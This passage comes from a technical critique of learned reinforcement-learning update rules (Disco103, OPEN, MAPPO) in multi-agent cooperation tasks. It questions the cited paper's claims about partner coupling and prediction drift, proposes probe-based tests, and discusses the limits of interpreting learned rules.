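Both rules made their agents worse partners on average, and Disco103's advantage comes entirely from the two scripted partners. These partners did best with an untrained agent, so an agent can apparently score well with them by staying out of the way. Disco103's agents had also learned much less about the task. Their own teams delivered soup in 9% of episodes, compared with 47% for MAPPO's. Their apparent flexibility may partly reflect this lack of training. One could check this by testing MAPPO agents from early in training, when their teams also scored about 2.8, and an agent that stands in a corner.

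Collisions don't fully explain the results either. OPEN's agents collided with the scripted partners less after training than before, but their return with those partners fell by 31.6. The source of the partner's experience also matters. After decoupled training, Disco103's advantage over MAPPO with the bank, measured as change from before training, shrank from 6.43 to 0.48. If Disco103 preserves flexibility, it does so only under some conditions.

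OPEN's results varied even more between tasks, so success in one new environment was a poor guide to success in another. In navigation, agents trained with OPEN gained about as much with unfamiliar partners as agents trained with Adam did. In Overcooked, the team trained with OPEN had a return of only 0.10, compared with 18.49 for the team trained with Adam, although the rest of the learning algorithm was the same.

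### Where the partner's experience comes from

The paper's most ambitious claim comes from a task in which two agents fly in formation and one can shield the other from the wind. Luo and Li varied how strongly one agent shielded the other without changing the reward function, and measured the team's average return over training.

| Strength of shielding | Disco103, coupled | Disco103, decoupled | MAPPO, coupled | MAPPO, decoupled |
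|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1 (standard) | 0.31 | −0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | −0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Disco103 did much worse with a decoupled partner, and the gap grew from 0.47 without shielding to 0.79 at the highest shielding strength. MAPPO was hardly affected. Luo and Li call this a scaling law of physical coupling, but more than half of Disco103's gap at the highest strength must have a cause other than shielding, because it is there without any.

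The gap also disappeared with more training. In the shorter runs at standard strength, Disco103's final return was 0.70 higher with a coupled partner. In runs eight times as long, it was 0.03 lower, with five runs per condition. The paper ranks the three algorithms by how much they depend on coupled partners, from MAPPO (lowest) to OPEN to Disco103 (highest), and attributes this order to how much of each algorithm was found by search. In the longer runs, the differences were −0.01 for MAPPO, 0.24 for OPEN and −0.03 for Disco103, so the order no longer held. These longer comparisons are small, but they suggest that the effect reflects how fast Disco103 learns early in training rather than a lasting property of the rule.

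### Whether the predictions drift

Luo and Li offer two explanations for Disco103's behaviour. The first is that an agent's update affects its later return both directly, through its own policy, and indirectly, through what its partner learns next. The outer loop found Disco103 in single-agent environments, where the indirect effect doesn't exist, so it didn't select for rules that account for that effect. This explanation follows from how the rule was trained, but we can't infer from it how much the omission reduces performance.

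The second explanation is that predictions developed in single-agent tasks drift when a partner keeps changing. Luo and Li report that Disco103's auxiliary predictions were sharp in single-agent tasks but became almost uniform with a learning partner. Their evidence is the same entropy of 8.485, which is above the maximum of 6.40 for 600 categories. They give almost exactly 8.485 as the maximum, which would require about 4,840 categories. Combining a 600-way prediction with a choice between eight actions would give only 4,800 categories and a maximum of 8.476, which is still below the reported entropy. They don't define the distribution they measured.

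Even with a correct definition, the entropy figure would not demonstrate drift, because it stayed almost constant throughout training and the paper gives no single-agent entropy for comparison. Predictions that were nearly uniform from the start would give the same result. A better test would be to train a probe to estimate future reward from the predictions while the partner is fixed, and then let the partner learn. If the probe's accuracy fell by more than in a control run where the partner stayed fixed, that would be evidence of drift.

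Such a result would matter for interpretation because a probe learns what a prediction means in particular circumstances. Suppose a cook's predictions show the same pattern whenever its partner picks up a plate, because this partner always delivers soup next. A probe could correctly label the pattern "large reward soon". If the partner later starts using plates to block the counter, the pattern may still appear even though the label is now wrong. The meta-network might then keep raising the probability of actions that lead to this situation until the agent's predictions adjusted to the partner's new behaviour.

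### The number of conditions to check

An empirical interpretation of a rule therefore applies to a particular version of the rule, environment, stage of training and set of partners. Testing many combinations quickly becomes impractical. The wind experiment tested six strengths of shielding, two algorithms and two kinds of partner training, with 12 runs of each combination, which took 288 training runs. Repeating it for five tasks and three training lengths would take 4,320.

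A quick early measurement that predicted later behaviour would help. Luo and Li tried one by slightly changing the focal agent's behaviour and measuring how much of the change came back through the partner's learning. The effect was smaller for Disco103 than for MAPPO. But adding this measurement to a statistical model didn't improve its predictions of how well agents would work with unfamiliar partners after a million steps. The measurement was also unreliable. Repeated measurements for Disco103 correlated at only 0.12 and −0.07 in the two tasks, so noise may have hidden a real relationship. Michaud and colleagues had similar difficulty using saliency maps to predict whether a learned reward would transfer.

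Adapting Disco103 to a new setting creates another version of the rule to interpret. Luo and Li continued its meta-training with partners and produced 48 new versions, but they report only how far the weights moved, not how well the new rules train agents. That distance doesn't show how much of an earlier analysis still applies, because swapping two internal units can move the weights a long way without changing the rule's behaviour. In an earlier experiment with shorter adaptation, the best adapted rules gained 0.21 with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, while the original gained 0.38, although both estimates were uncertain.

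A rule uses the same weights for every agent it trains, so an analyst who finds a mechanism in Disco103's roughly 750,000 weights doesn't have to find it again for a larger agent. The analyst can also feed the meta-network constructed inputs without training an agent. But the same mechanism can matter in one task and not in another, as Luo found for Disco103's memory in Catch and Breakout.

Readable formulas are more promising, because a proof can cover many environments at once. Lion's bound on every parameter, for example, holds for any sufficiently smooth loss, so it doesn't have to be checked for each task. Other guarantees can fail when several agents learn together. Mirror learning's guarantee that return never falls assumes that the environment stays the same between updates, but a partner that is also learning changes the environment. Two agents can also each have a clear objective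 when no single objective describes the pair. If one agent controls x and lowers xy, while the other controls y and lowers −xy, each follows the exact gradient of its own loss. Together they follow (−y, x), the rotating rule that no loss function can describe. Agents that follow exact gradients of a shared return avoid this problem, but a learned rule need not follow such a gradient.

Symbolic distillation also works poorly on rules with memory and many inputs, such as OPEN and DiscoRL, and these are the rules that most need formulas. It may therefore be more realistic to search for readable rules from the start, as *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* did with a language model, than to translate large networks afterwards, at least where a good hand-written starting point exists.

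Automated analysis could reduce the work of checking many settings. Barez and colleagues (2026) count it among six main directions in research on networks' internal workings. They also warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. An automated investigator like the one in AuditBench could repeat the policy swap for every new task and partner, which mostly takes computation. Interpreting the results is harder. In Overcooked, for example, Disco103 had the better average only when the scripted partners were grouped with the rest.
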